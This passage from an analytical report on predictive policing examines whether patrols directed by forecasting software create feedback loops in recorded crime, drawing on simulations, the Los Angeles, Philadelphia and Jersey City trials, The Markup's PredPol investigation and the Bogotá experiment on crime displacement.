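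A bigger weakness is the unrealistic amount of crime. One run had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every square, far more than a real neighbourhood sees. With a more realistic profile drawn from police data for Hackney, in London (which the paper labels Kent), the loop was weaker and recorded crime bore little relation to true crime. Chapman and colleagues call this result inconclusive. Their study shows that chance can start a loop, but gives little idea of how quickly this would happen in a real town.

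### Ordinary hot spots policing has the same loop

A police force that gives up prediction software usually goes back to maps of recent crime. Semsar and colleagues compared this approach with the prediction software PredPol in Baltimore. They modeled ordinary hot spots policing with kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded crime over the surrounding area and sums the results to show where crime is densest. One version used the past month's records, while another version and PredPol each used a year's.

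Their simulation covered 300 days from January 2019 and treated the real police records as all the crime that had happened. Each day the software placed the officers, and a neighbourhood with k officers detected each of its crimes with probability

1 − 0.5^k

In the simulations, one officer detects half the crimes in a neighbourhood and four detect 94%. The researchers ran each of eight scenarios 20 times, covering every combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and victims who reported 40% of crimes or none.

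PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight scenarios. It was the fairest between neighbourhoods in six, and between Black and white neighbourhoods in five or six, depending on the measure. The one-month map was the least fair between neighbourhoods in all eight.

PredPol's fairness between neighbourhoods worsened over the 300 days in every scenario. Fairness worsened in six scenarios with the one-month map and in only three with the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six scenarios, so PredPol's lead may not last. A longer memory seems to slow the feedback loop, as it did in the urn model. A city that replaces PredPol with a monthly crime map keeps the loop and, by these results, starts out less fair.

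Accuracy here means the share of crimes that officers detected, and the detection formula gives a higher share when officers are spread evenly. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime and share four officers. If all four go to one neighbourhood, they detect 94% of its crimes and none of the other's, or 47% overall. If two go to each, they detect 75%. This probably explains much of the link that Semsar and colleagues found between accuracy and fairness between neighbourhoods, a link that was clearer when there were more officers. The link does not show that fairer forecasts predict crime better.

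The racial pattern differed from Oakland's. When PredPol learned from aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it learned from all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and Mount Vernon and Canton were among the places it over-policed most often. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. The racial gap narrowed in some scenarios, but only because patrols were moving away from the group of neighbourhoods that started with more police. Semsar and colleagues suspect that in a longer run the gap would reopen, with the other group receiving more police.

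These results measure fairness against the crime recorded by police. If Baltimore's officers had already recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, the extra patrols there would appear justified. The study therefore cannot detect the kind of bias in the original records that Lum and Isaac found, although it can show how a feedback loop changes where police are sent.

### Adding deterrence

In all the simulations above, crime stays the same whatever the police do, which Semsar and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Mathematicians who model hot spots have tended to make the opposite simplification. *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) reviewed twenty papers, at least five of which included police. In the one that the review treats as typical, police deter crime and the model places them wherever they reduce crime most.

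Newer simulations do include deterrence. In *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, the burglary rate at a house is multiplied by

e^(−β × police density)

where β sets how strongly police deter burglars. Besides letting hot spots escape the patrols, late data can make burglary rise and fall in cycles, and getting the data sooner steadied crime more than adding police did. But the signal that the officers follow is a delayed version of all the burglary in the model, so their presence has no effect on what gets recorded. The paper's maps of Chicago in late 2025 suggest that this matters in practice: police stops were frequent in some areas with little burglary.

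*CrimeMind* (2025), a simulation in which language models play the people of a city, imitated a plan that Dallas adopted to reduce violent crime. Police went to areas with high crime counts and arrested the ten most active offenders after each step. Total crime fell from 7,926 incidents to 5,218. It fell by about half in the hot spots and by 18% (calculated here) outside them. Because patrols and arrests changed together, the result does not show how much of the drop came from patrols. *A Digital Shadow for Modeling, Studying and Preventing Urban Crime* (2025) focuses on patrols and makes an offence less likely where police are present or have visited often in the past month.

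*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (October 2026), which simulates Bolivia, covers more of the problem. In the model, hot spots policing reduces risk in the places it targets and pushes some crime into other places. Victims' willingness to report crime depends on their trust in institutions, how fairly officials treat people and how well witnesses are protected. The model counts true and reported crime separately, so if a reform leads more victims to report, the increase is not mistaken for a rise in crime. But the paper does not list patrols among the influences on what enters the records.

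None of these models appears to retrain a forecast on crimes that its own patrols discovered. So although some simulations of crime include deterrence, those that test the detection loop do not yet.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from one assumption: how much more likely a crime is to enter the records in a place with police. Call this ratio g. In the urn model it was 1/(1 − w), so under the top-ranked rule area A, with crime rate a, keeps the patrols from area B, with crime rate b, as long as

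g × a > b

B can therefore have almost g times as much crime as A and still rank lower. The table gives g for each study, calculated here from that study's stated assumptions.

| Study | Source of crime data | How patrols affect records | g | Do patrols reduce crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Oakland drug records, compared with a health survey | 20% more recorded crime where police go | 1.2 | No |
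| Akpinar and colleagues | Crimes simulated from a victimisation survey in Bogotá | No effect | 1 | No |
| FRA | Invented city, partly based on Berlin car thefts | A visit makes detection five times as likely | 5 | No |
| Chapman and colleagues | Random crimes on a grid; English police data | Recording rises with the forecast | At least 2.5 in one run | No |
| Semsar and colleagues | Baltimore police records | k officers detect a share 1 − 0.5^k | 1.75 for one officer if victims report; unlimited if they do not | No |
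| *FairSense* | The simulated Bogotá crimes | Police discover 80–100% in hot spots and 20–50% elsewhere | 1.6 to 5 | No |
| *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* | Invented burglaries | No effect | 1 | Yes |

Lum and Isaac assumed a mild loop in their Oakland test. Under their rule, a flagged area could stay ranked above another area only if the other had less than 20% more crime. Most of the inequality they found was already in the arrest records before the loop began. FRA assumed a much stronger loop, which could keep police away from an area with nearly five times as much crime as the one they patrolled. The Bogotá simulation has no loop, but the city's highest and lowest reporting rates differ by a factor of 2.5. This difference distorts the data more than the extra recording in the Oakland test does, and it would be present from the first day.

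*FairSense* simulated policing in Bogotá under 105 combinations of discovery rates inside and outside the hot spots. Differences between districts in how over-policed they were rose from under 1% at the start to about 22% on average. The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in this unfairness, and the rate inside explained 5%. This is expected from the ratio g, because raising the outside rate from 20% to 50% cuts g by more than half, while raising the inside rate from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter.

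The racial results differ because a feedback loop favours whichever area has the most recorded incidents in its data, and that area varies by offence. Simulations using drug arrests in Oakland and aggravated assaults in Baltimore favoured mainly Black or other non-white neighbourhoods, while those using the full set of Baltimore crimes often favoured white ones. Neither city's result shows which neighbourhoods another city's system would favour.

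The same ratio shows how much difference deterrence could make. If a patrol cuts crime in its area by a share c, the patrolled area's records shrink by that share too, and the advantage from extra recording disappears when

c = 1 − 1/g

With Lum and Isaac's assumption, a 17% fall in crime would be enough. In Baltimore, with one officer in a neighbourhood and victims who report 40% of crimes, it would take a 43% fall, and with FRA's assumption an 80% fall. It is not known which of these is closest to real policing, because every study with a loop assumed a value of g instead of measuring it on actual patrols.

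## What deployed systems show about crime, arrests and the loop

Real patrols could supply the missing value of g. Researchers would compare predicted places that officers visited with equally risky places that they did not, and count the records from each. The result would combine g with any deterrence: if patrols cut crime by a share c, they multiply the number of records by

g × (1 − c)

A detection loop requires a ratio above 1, and below 1, patrols lower the area's forecast. Most field studies were designed to test whether crime or arrests changed, but some contain the figures needed to estimate this ratio.

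### Trials in Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Shreveport

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested PredPol's formula in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately predicted where burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles would occur. Each usually picked 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres for a 12-hour shift. A random draw decided which map the officers received, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days. In Kent, England, the researchers compared the accuracy of the two methods but gave neither map to officers, so patrols could not produce the crimes that made a forecast appear accurate.

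The algorithm was more accurate than the analyst in both places. In Maidstone, in Kent, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% of recorded crime, compared with 6.8% for the analyst's. Each set of boxes covered only about 0.1% of the land. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% and the analyst's 2.1%, with each map tested on days when officers had the other one.

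The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. On days when officers had its map, each extra 1,000 minutes they spent in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, the figure people usually quote. But the experiment randomized only which map officers got, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had no calls to answer, so they would have had less time for the boxes on days with a lot of crime. This could produce the same pattern even if the patrols deterred no crime.

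The randomised comparison shows almost no difference in recorded crime. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the target crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's map. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

The most useful numbers on the feedback loop come from Southwest, where the algorithm drew its boxes even on days when officers had the analyst's map instead. The boxes contained 46 recorded crimes over the 117 days when officers had the analyst's map, and 38 over the 117 days when they had the boxes. The ratio of the second count to the first is 0.83, with a 95% range from about 0.5 to 1.3 (calculated for this report). Patrolling the boxes probably did not increase the number of these crimes recorded, but the counts are too small to be sure.

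The algorithm's boxes also moved very little. In Southwest, 97% of them were selected again the next day and 62% after thirty days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. A detection loop would keep boxes in place, but so would a model using a full year of data in a city where crime stays in the same places. Mohler and colleagues suggested adding patrol times and locations, which PredPol's formula omits, to the model.

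*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested different ways of using a forecast. A program called HunchLab picked three squares, each about the size of a city block, in each of 20 police districts for one eight-hour shift a day. In five districts, officers heard about the squares at roll call. Five other districts also assigned a marked car to the squares, and another five also assigned an unmarked car. Officers in the remaining five never saw the forecast. The experiment covered property crime for three months and then, after the districts were randomly reassigned, violent crime for three months.

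In districts that used marked cars, property crime in and around the predicted squares was 31% lower than in the control districts. The 95% range is wide, from 73% lower to 78% higher, because crime counts were low. The five control districts together had only 68 property crimes in and around their predicted squares in three months. Violent crime was 24% higher with marked cars, but that figure is based on even fewer crimes. The roll-call briefings and unmarked cars made no clear difference to property crime.

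The research organisation RAND ran an earlier randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, published in 2014. The trial found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. The same review cites Atlanta, where crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that piloted PredPol in 2013 and rose in the zones without it. That was a before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the two zones.

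### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses the Los Angeles data to test whether the algorithm changed who was arrested. In the Southwest division, officers made 1,887 arrests of Black people on analyst days and 1,818 on algorithm days, compared with 843 and 811 arrests of Latino people and 110 and 73 of white people. Across the three divisions, the racial proportions of arrests on analyst and algorithm days differed no more than chance would explain (p = 0.70).

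Few of these arrests had anything to do with the forecast. Only 6% of those on algorithm days took place inside the boxes (calculated here), so even a large change there would barely show in the totals for a division. The counts from inside the boxes are more informative:

| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
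| White people | 20 | 32 |
| All three groups | 169 | 326 |

These figures are sums over the three divisions, adjusted because North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues again found no significant difference in the racial proportions (p = 0.40). But that test compared only proportions, and the number of arrests of Black people in the boxes more than doubled.

The doubling does not measure g, because the algorithm chose boxes with more crime than the analyst's, and officers would make more arrests there anyway. To allow for this, Brantingham and colleagues divided arrests by recorded crimes. The resulting rate was about the same under both maps in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%).

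The paper bases those rates on 714 crimes in Foothill's algorithm boxes, but Mohler and colleagues counted only 22 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles there during the trial. Other offences can hardly account for the gap, so the 714 may cover a longer period than the arrests do. A cleaner check would have compared arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had them and on days when they did not. The trial produced the maps needed for this comparison, but the paper does not make it.

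Even a perfect version of this study could not have revealed a detection loop, because the algorithm and the analysts worked from the same records. The software re-estimated its parameters every morning from the past year of crime reports, which covered both algorithm days and analyst days. If early patrols in one neighbourhood added records, both methods would draw on them, and both might send officers back. Comparing algorithm days with analyst days cancels out any effect the two share, so the result would not show the loop.

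Bias that existed before the trial cancels out in the same way. If both maps sent 70% of patrols to a neighbourhood with half the crime, the study would find no difference between them. Semsar and colleagues point out that the study also did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use. A test of the loop would have to give whole districts different systems, each learning only from its own district's records, and run for years. The longest of the three Los Angeles field periods was 239 days.

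The Los Angeles system was also unlikely to show a loop driven by arrests. It learned only from reports of burglary and vehicle crime, so an extra drug arrest in a box could not raise that box's score. Brantingham and colleagues make this point themselves, and warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system learns from arrests or from offences that officers can choose whether to pursue. They showed only that replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's did not detectably change the racial mix of arrests over several months.

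### Boxes that officers never received

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, compared predicted boxes that officers received with similar ones that they did not. The police, in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, used PredPol. On 20 November 2019 they added home and commercial burglary to the list of offences that the software used for its forecast. From then on officers received boxes based on the new list, but the software kept calculating boxes from the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes based on the old list from before the change, when officers received them, with those from after it, when they did not. The analysis adjusted for each box's usual level of crime and its recent incidents.

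When officers received a box, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in a shift, from an average of 9.3. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.58 per 1,000, compared with an average of 0.49. Traffic incidents, most of which are recorded only because an officer stopped someone, rose by 0.78 from an average of 1.7.

The next table compares these results with the earlier trials. It shows the estimated number of records an area produced when police sent patrols there, relative to similar areas or days without them. The Los Angeles and Jabri figures were calculated for this report from the published results.

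| Study | Records counted | Ratio, g × (1 − c) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler and colleagues (Southwest) | Burglary and vehicle crime | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Ratcliffe and colleagues (marked cars) | Property crime | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Ratcliffe and colleagues (marked cars) | Violent crime | 1.2 | Includes 1 |
| Jabri | Serious property and violent crime | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Jabri | Calls about gunshots | 2.2 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
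| Jabri | Traffic incidents | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

For crimes that victims usually report, most of the estimates are below 1. They are above 1 for traffic incidents and for calls about gunshots, which can come from residents or from officers who hear the shots.

The gunshot calls matter most here because they were one of the model's inputs. Sending officers to a box produced more of the records that would raise its next forecast, which is one step of a detection loop in a working system. But in this city, serious crime fell by about five times as much as gunshot calls rose, and most of those crimes were inputs too, so on balance patrols should have lowered a box's score. A model that learned from traffic stops alone would have had nothing to offset the increase. Jabri likewise concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the types of crime in the data.

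These estimates are rough. The police kept no data on where their cars went, so the estimates measure the effect of sending officers a box, whether or not anyone drove there. As a check, Jabri used a neural network to reconstruct the risk scores and compared boxes just above and just below the software's cutoff. Serious crime fell in this comparison too, but by 64%, about twice as much as in the main analysis. Jabri didn't track the forecasts over time in either analysis to see whether the extra records brought patrols back to the same places.

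Jabri's findings on race are less reassuring than those of Brantingham and colleagues in Los Angeles. In and around boxes that officers received, arrests of white people for serious violence fell while arrests of Black people did not, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019). The two studies are compatible because Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri compared sending officers a box with not sending it.

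### Whether officers follow the forecast

A forecast can't start a feedback loop if officers ignore it. In Philadelphia, where police cars had no tracking devices, observers rode along on 101 shifts and noted what the crew was doing every 15 minutes. Although the crews had no other regular duties, at least half of the cars were in the target squares for only about three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift. Ratcliffe and colleagues had even agreed to vary the squares slightly at random, because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place.

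Departments outside a trial may pay even less attention to predictions. In 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, and Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies. The reporters had found the predictions on an unprotected server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, these neighbourhoods also had more arrests per resident.

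That pattern could come from a detection loop, from older habits of policing or from real differences in crime. A more direct test compared arrests in the same areas on days with and without a prediction and found no difference. Either officers did not go where the software sent them, or they went and made no more arrests than usual. Patrol logs would show which happened, but nearly every agency refused to release them. Many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer open the logs.

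Some agencies described how they used the forecasts. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, never passed them on to individual officers. In Boone County, Indiana, commanders used them to get a general sense of where crime was occurring. The police in Decatur, Georgia, said the software did help them decide where to patrol. In Los Angeles, which had logs, the police inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the predicted locations.

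PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called The Markup's data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said one Texas department had accidentally created duplicate predictions, and the server also held test reports for former customers. The reporters kept the Texas predictions because the department had received them, and removed reports dated after a customer had left. MacDonald also said the software had no information about who lived in an area, and some areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. His reply answers the charge that the software uses race, but not the problem that reporting rates differ between neighbourhoods.

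The company told customers to leave out drug offences and others where officers have discretion, but some departments included them. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 predictions of drug crime, and its police chief later called the software "a useless tool". Those predictions would be a natural place to look for a detection loop, but without patrol logs nobody can tell whether officers acted on them.

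Plainfield's police department, also in New Jersey, was the only one to supply patrol logs for a long enough period. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares 23,760 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Officers had visited only 129 of the predicted places at the predicted time. Fewer than 100 of the other predictions, or under half a percent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime.

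That rate understates how well the software did, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it was predicting. Even if each crime had fallen in a different predicted box, only about 1.4% of predictions would have been correct (calculated here). The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which The Markup judged slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

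The Plainfield data cannot show whether patrols led police to record more crime. Officers visited 81 of the places with predictions of burglary, robbery or serious assault, and police recorded no matching crime in any of them. If these predictions had succeeded at the same rates as those for unvisited places, police would have recorded only about 0.3 matching crimes, so finding none is uninformative.

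The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Plainfield police officials said the software had never directed patrols and that all 129 visits were coincidences. But the company's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant as saying he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the prediction boxes. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to the findings and was about to close. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code.

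### Chicago's list and records from unlawful policing

Police can use a list of people long after the day the forecast was made. In a 2016 study of the 2013 pilot of Chicago's heat list, RAND researchers Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that police had used the list to find suspects after shootings rather than to prevent shootings.

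This may be the start of a detection loop for individuals, since the list drew on arrest records and being on it seems to have led to arrests. The study did not follow later versions of the list to see whether those arrests raised anyone's score. The Markup cites a Chicago Sun-Times finding that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no record of violence. That figure could reflect any mix of the list's own effect, bias in the arrests it drew on, and differences in the risk of being shot.

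A newer Chicago model forecasts where crime will occur. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), an interview study about it, reports that the model's developers found "enforcement bias", meaning that police patrolled or made arrests unevenly across neighbourhoods. Researchers still disagree about what to do with such evidence.

As in the Oakland simulation, biased records can distort a forecast without a feedback loop. In 2019, Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racist or otherwise illegal policing. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) summarises their warning that such systems often rely on data from periods of "dirty" policing. The researchers found the clearest link in Chicago, where the heat list drew directly on records from such a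 period. They saw a high risk of the same in New Orleans, but too little information was public to judge Maricopa County, Arizona.

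## Whether crime moves when police concentrate on a place

In several of the trials above, recorded crime fell where police sent patrols. The city benefits only if those offences did not happen somewhere else. Critics of hot spots policing have long argued that patrols only move crime nearby. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) cites a version of this objection from 1976.

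### How crime can move, and how benefits can spread

A burglar who sees patrols on one street may break into a house on the next (a change of place), wait until the patrols end (time) or choose a house with a hidden back door (target). A drug dealer may stop selling on a street corner and take orders by phone (method) or turn to shoplifting (offence). If police arrest the dealer, someone else may take over the corner, which criminologists count as displacement of offenders.

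Most evaluations check only whether crime moved to the surrounding streets, according to *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a review of 65 studies. In St Louis, researchers testing patrols against gun violence also counted assaults without guns and crimes in the hours when the patrols were off, and found no displacement of any kind. In Newark, overall violence fell around the target area and outside the operation's hours, but robbery seemed to move both to nearby streets and to other hours.

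Evaluators kept finding that when police concentrated on a place, crime also fell in places they had not targeted. In 1994 Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd called this a diffusion of benefits. Offenders with a lasting motive would be expected to move elsewhere instead, which is called displacement. Someone who steals for a living still needs money when an officer is standing in the usual street, and another street may do just as well.

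Crime could stay put, or even fall on nearby streets, for several reasons. Offenders rarely know where a police operation ends, so they may avoid nearby streets too. Police may arrest people who also offend a few blocks away. Some crime depends on the features of one place. A drug market may need a derelict building for hiding stock and a main road that brings customers, and the next block may have neither. A fight outside a bar starts with a brief quarrel, and if an officer's presence prevents it, the two people are unlikely to fight somewhere else later.

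### Buffer zones and the weighted displacement quotient

Researchers look for either effect in a buffer zone, an area surrounding the target where police do nothing new. They compare crime there with crime in a control area that they assume the operation did not affect. In the studies that Braga and colleagues reviewed, buffers range from a 50-metre ring to whole neighbouring police beats.

The weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) compares the change in the buffer with the change in the target. Let A, B and C be the number of crimes in the target, buffer and control area, with 0 for the period before the operation and 1 for the period during it:

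WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole city. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 70 in the target, rises from 100 to 105 in the buffer and stays at 1,000 in the control area. Then

WDQ = (0.105 − 0.100) / (0.070 − 0.100) ≈ −0.17

Crime fell by 30 in the target area and rose by five in the buffer area around it, so displacement cancelled a sixth of the reduction. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement cancelled the whole reduction, and a quotient below −1 would mean that the operation left the two areas worse off overall. A positive quotient would mean that crime fell in the buffer as well. These interpretations hold only if crime in the target fell relative to the control area.

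The quotient depends heavily on the choice of control area. If crime there had risen from 1,000 to 1,100, the same counts in the target and buffer would give +0.13. The buffer's five extra crimes would then count as diffusion, because crime in the buffer rose by less than in the rest of the city.

Small counts also change by chance. If crimes occur independently, the number in a buffer can easily go from 100 to 105, or to 90, even if the underlying risk stays the same. Allowing for chance in the buffer alone, the 95% range for the quotient in the example runs from about −1.1 to +0.8 (calculated here). The same result could come from complete displacement or strong diffusion, so researchers have to combine many evaluations to learn much.

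### What the reviews found

Braga and colleagues reviewed studies of hot spots policing for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policies. They searched for studies up to February 2017 and included 65, which contain 78 tests of hot spots policing. Of these tests, 62 reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder.

They expressed the average effect as Cohen's d, the difference between treated and control places divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.132 in favour of hot spots policing. The effect was smaller in randomised trials (0.109) than in other designs (0.171), and much smaller in unpublished studies and reports (0.060) than in journal articles (0.200). When they used a standard method to fill in studies that seemed to be missing, the average fell to 0.103.

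Braga and colleagues could combine 40 tests of displacement. In 29 of them, crime near the treated places fell relative to crime near the control places, and the average effect was 0.086 in the direction of diffusion. Only one study, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement, and violent crime on its patrolled beats dropped by more than the amount that moved. A 2011 review of 16 studies by Bowers and colleagues, which Braga and colleagues cite, also found that diffusion was more likely than displacement.

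By the usual convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, so 0.132 looks barely worth the effort. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, argue that Cohen's d is the wrong measure for counts of crimes. Its value depends on how researchers turn counts into rates, and the studies cover places as different as single buildings and police districts. They recalculated the results as a ratio of rates, which in the notation above is

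(A₀ × C₁) / (A₁ × C₀)

A ratio above 1 means crime in the treated places fell relative to the control places. The average ratio was 1.161. Braga and Weisburd describe this as a 16% reduction, twice the 8.1% they derive from Cohen's d. But crime after the operation is in the denominator, so the fall is 1 − 1/1.161, or about 14%. The last column of the table applies this correction to their results.

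| Comparison | Tests | Cohen's d | Ratio | Relative fall in crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated places, all designs | 60 | 0.120 | 1.161 | 14% |
| Treated places, randomised trials | 32 | 0.096 | 1.118 | 11% |
| Treated places, other designs | 28 | 0.152 | 1.212 | 17% |
| Surrounding areas | 26 | 0.033 | 1.069 | 6%, not significant |

Braga and Weisburd are right that a reduction of this size matters, because it comes on top of what ordinary policing achieves and applies where crime is concentrated. In Jersey City, 56 violent hot spots covered about 6% of the city's junctions and street segments but accounted for a fifth of its robberies. A 14% fall in robberies there would cut the city's total by about 3%, provided none moved elsewhere.

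In the last row of the table, which covers 26 tests instead of 40, the average diffusion effect is no longer statistically significant on either measure (p = 0.115 for Cohen's d and 0.089 for the ratio). Braga and Weisburd could use only studies that reported the necessary counts, which excluded the three studies with the largest significant diffusion effects in the 2019 review. The claim that nearby streets usually benefit therefore depends heavily on a few studies. The evidence against large displacement nearby is stronger, since none of the 26 tests found a significant increase in surrounding crime on the ratio measure.

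### Jersey City

One of those three studies is the only one in the review designed mainly to detect displacement. Weisburd and colleagues chose two places in Jersey City, New Jersey, where they would have a good chance of detecting any displacement: Cornelison Avenue, known for street prostitution, and Storms Avenue, known for drugs and violence. The surrounding streets had enough crime for a fall to be visible but not so much that it would hide a rise. The researchers also preferred crimes committed for money, because those offenders would feel pressure to continue elsewhere.

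The researchers drew two rings around each target, one next to it and one further out. Officers had maps of the boundaries and had to justify any arrest they made in the rings. Twelve trained observers recorded what they saw on single blocks during 6,129 periods of 20 minutes each, spread before, during and after the operations. These counts did not come from police records, so extra patrols could not inflate them.

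In the first month, observed prostitution in the target area fell by almost 70%, from about three events per observation to one. Adjusted for citywide trends, it also fell by 63% in the inner ring and 55% in the outer ring. At the drug site, observed dealing and drug use in the target area fell by 55% in the first month. The adjusted falls in its rings ranged from 33% to 80%, but observers had seen so little drug activity there initially that the falls could be due to chance. Public disorder, such as street drinking and loud disputes, fell significantly in both rings.

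Interviews with 98 people arrested in the two target areas help explain why so little crime moved. Most lived close to where they worked and knew people there. Moving into another dealer's territory could be dangerous. One interviewee said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf." Only three of the prostitutes and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site said they had changed location. But police had arrested all of them inside the target areas, so the interviews would miss anyone who had moved away for good. An ethnographer who worked in and around the prostitution site also found that some women had given up prostitution.

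The operations involved much more than patrols. At Storms Avenue, a nine-officer task force replaced the usual two officers, and prosecutors pursued 21 violent offenders and tried to keep them in jail before trial. At Cornelison Avenue, police ran seven undercover operations against clients, had a wooded area fenced off and worked with groups that offered drug treatment. People in jail or treatment cannot move to the next street. A system that only sends a patrol car to a box leaves offenders free to move, so it may displace more crime.

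The study also had no comparison sites, so the researchers used emergency calls to adjust for citywide trends. They had planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because police did not carry out the operation consistently. The best test of displacement therefore does not cover burglary, one of the crimes that place-based prediction most often targets.

### Bogotá

A much larger experiment in Bogotá did include property crime. In 2016 the city identified 1,919 street segments (stretches between two junctions) with moderate to high crime. It randomly assigned 756 of them to extra patrols and 201 to better municipal services, such as street lighting and rubbish collection; 75 segments received both. On the patrolled streets, police time rose from about 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) report modest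 effects on the treated streets and displacement nearby, especially of property crime. They say the results rule out a fall of more than 2% in total crime.

The working-paper version, *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), reports the intervals behind this conclusion. The estimates combine the effects of patrols and services on the treated streets with those on streets within 250 metres.

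| Crimes reported to police | Estimated change in the city | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −583 to +1,720 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property | +990 | −167 to +1,769 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent | −177 | −786 to +250 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicides and sexual assaults | −60 | −159 to +43 | −176 to +56 |

Every interval includes zero. The best evidence that property and violent crime behaved differently is the gap between them, which would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.071). Blattman and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that thieves have a lasting motive and many violent offenders do not.

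Displacement alone does not easily explain the property figures, though. The estimated effect was a fall of 0.033 property crimes per patrolled street, or about 25 crimes in all, and a rise of 0.015 per street on the roughly 52,000 streets nearby, or about 780 crimes (both totals calculated here). For displacement to account for a rise about 30 times the fall, burglars and thieves would have had to commit many more crimes after moving. Chance probably accounts for much of the difference, because both estimates are imprecise. The estimated spillover also turned slightly negative when the researchers counted how many patrolled streets lay within 250 metres, instead of checking only whether there was at least one.

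Bogotá's 2% limit mainly rules out a large spread of benefits to surrounding streets, not a large effect on the treated streets themselves. The treated streets accounted for only about 1.6% of the city's reported crime (calculated here from the average on control streets), so total crime could not have fallen by 2% even if patrols and services had eliminated every offence on them. A fall that large would also have required benefits to spread to thousands of surrounding streets. The limit does not contradict the Campbell reviews outright, because the average diffusion effect in an earlier edition, a fall of 0.104 standard deviations, lies just inside Bogotá's 90% interval for extra patrols, which runs from −0.110 to +0.124.

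Blattman and colleagues criticise the reviews for overstating the precision of small studies. Half of the studies had fewer than about 30 treated places, yet eight of 13 spillover estimates in that earlier edition had p-values below 0.001, a precision that the Bogotá experiment never reached with 1,919 streets. In Bogotá, streets near the centre were close to a treated street under almost any random assignment, and they had more crime anyway. A conventional analysis would have mistaken this for large and highly significant displacement. The researchers corrected for it by weighting the streets and simulating the random assignment many times.

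Braga and Weisburd's recalculation supports this criticism, although they do not remark on it. Measured by Cohen's d, the diffusion effects in the Lowell and Boston hot spots trials both have p-values below 0.001. The p-values rise to 0.65 and 0.58 when the effects are expressed as ratios, allowing for crime counts that vary more than pure chance would suggest. The Philadelphia foot patrol result, the only significant case of displacement, also loses its significance (p = 0.40).

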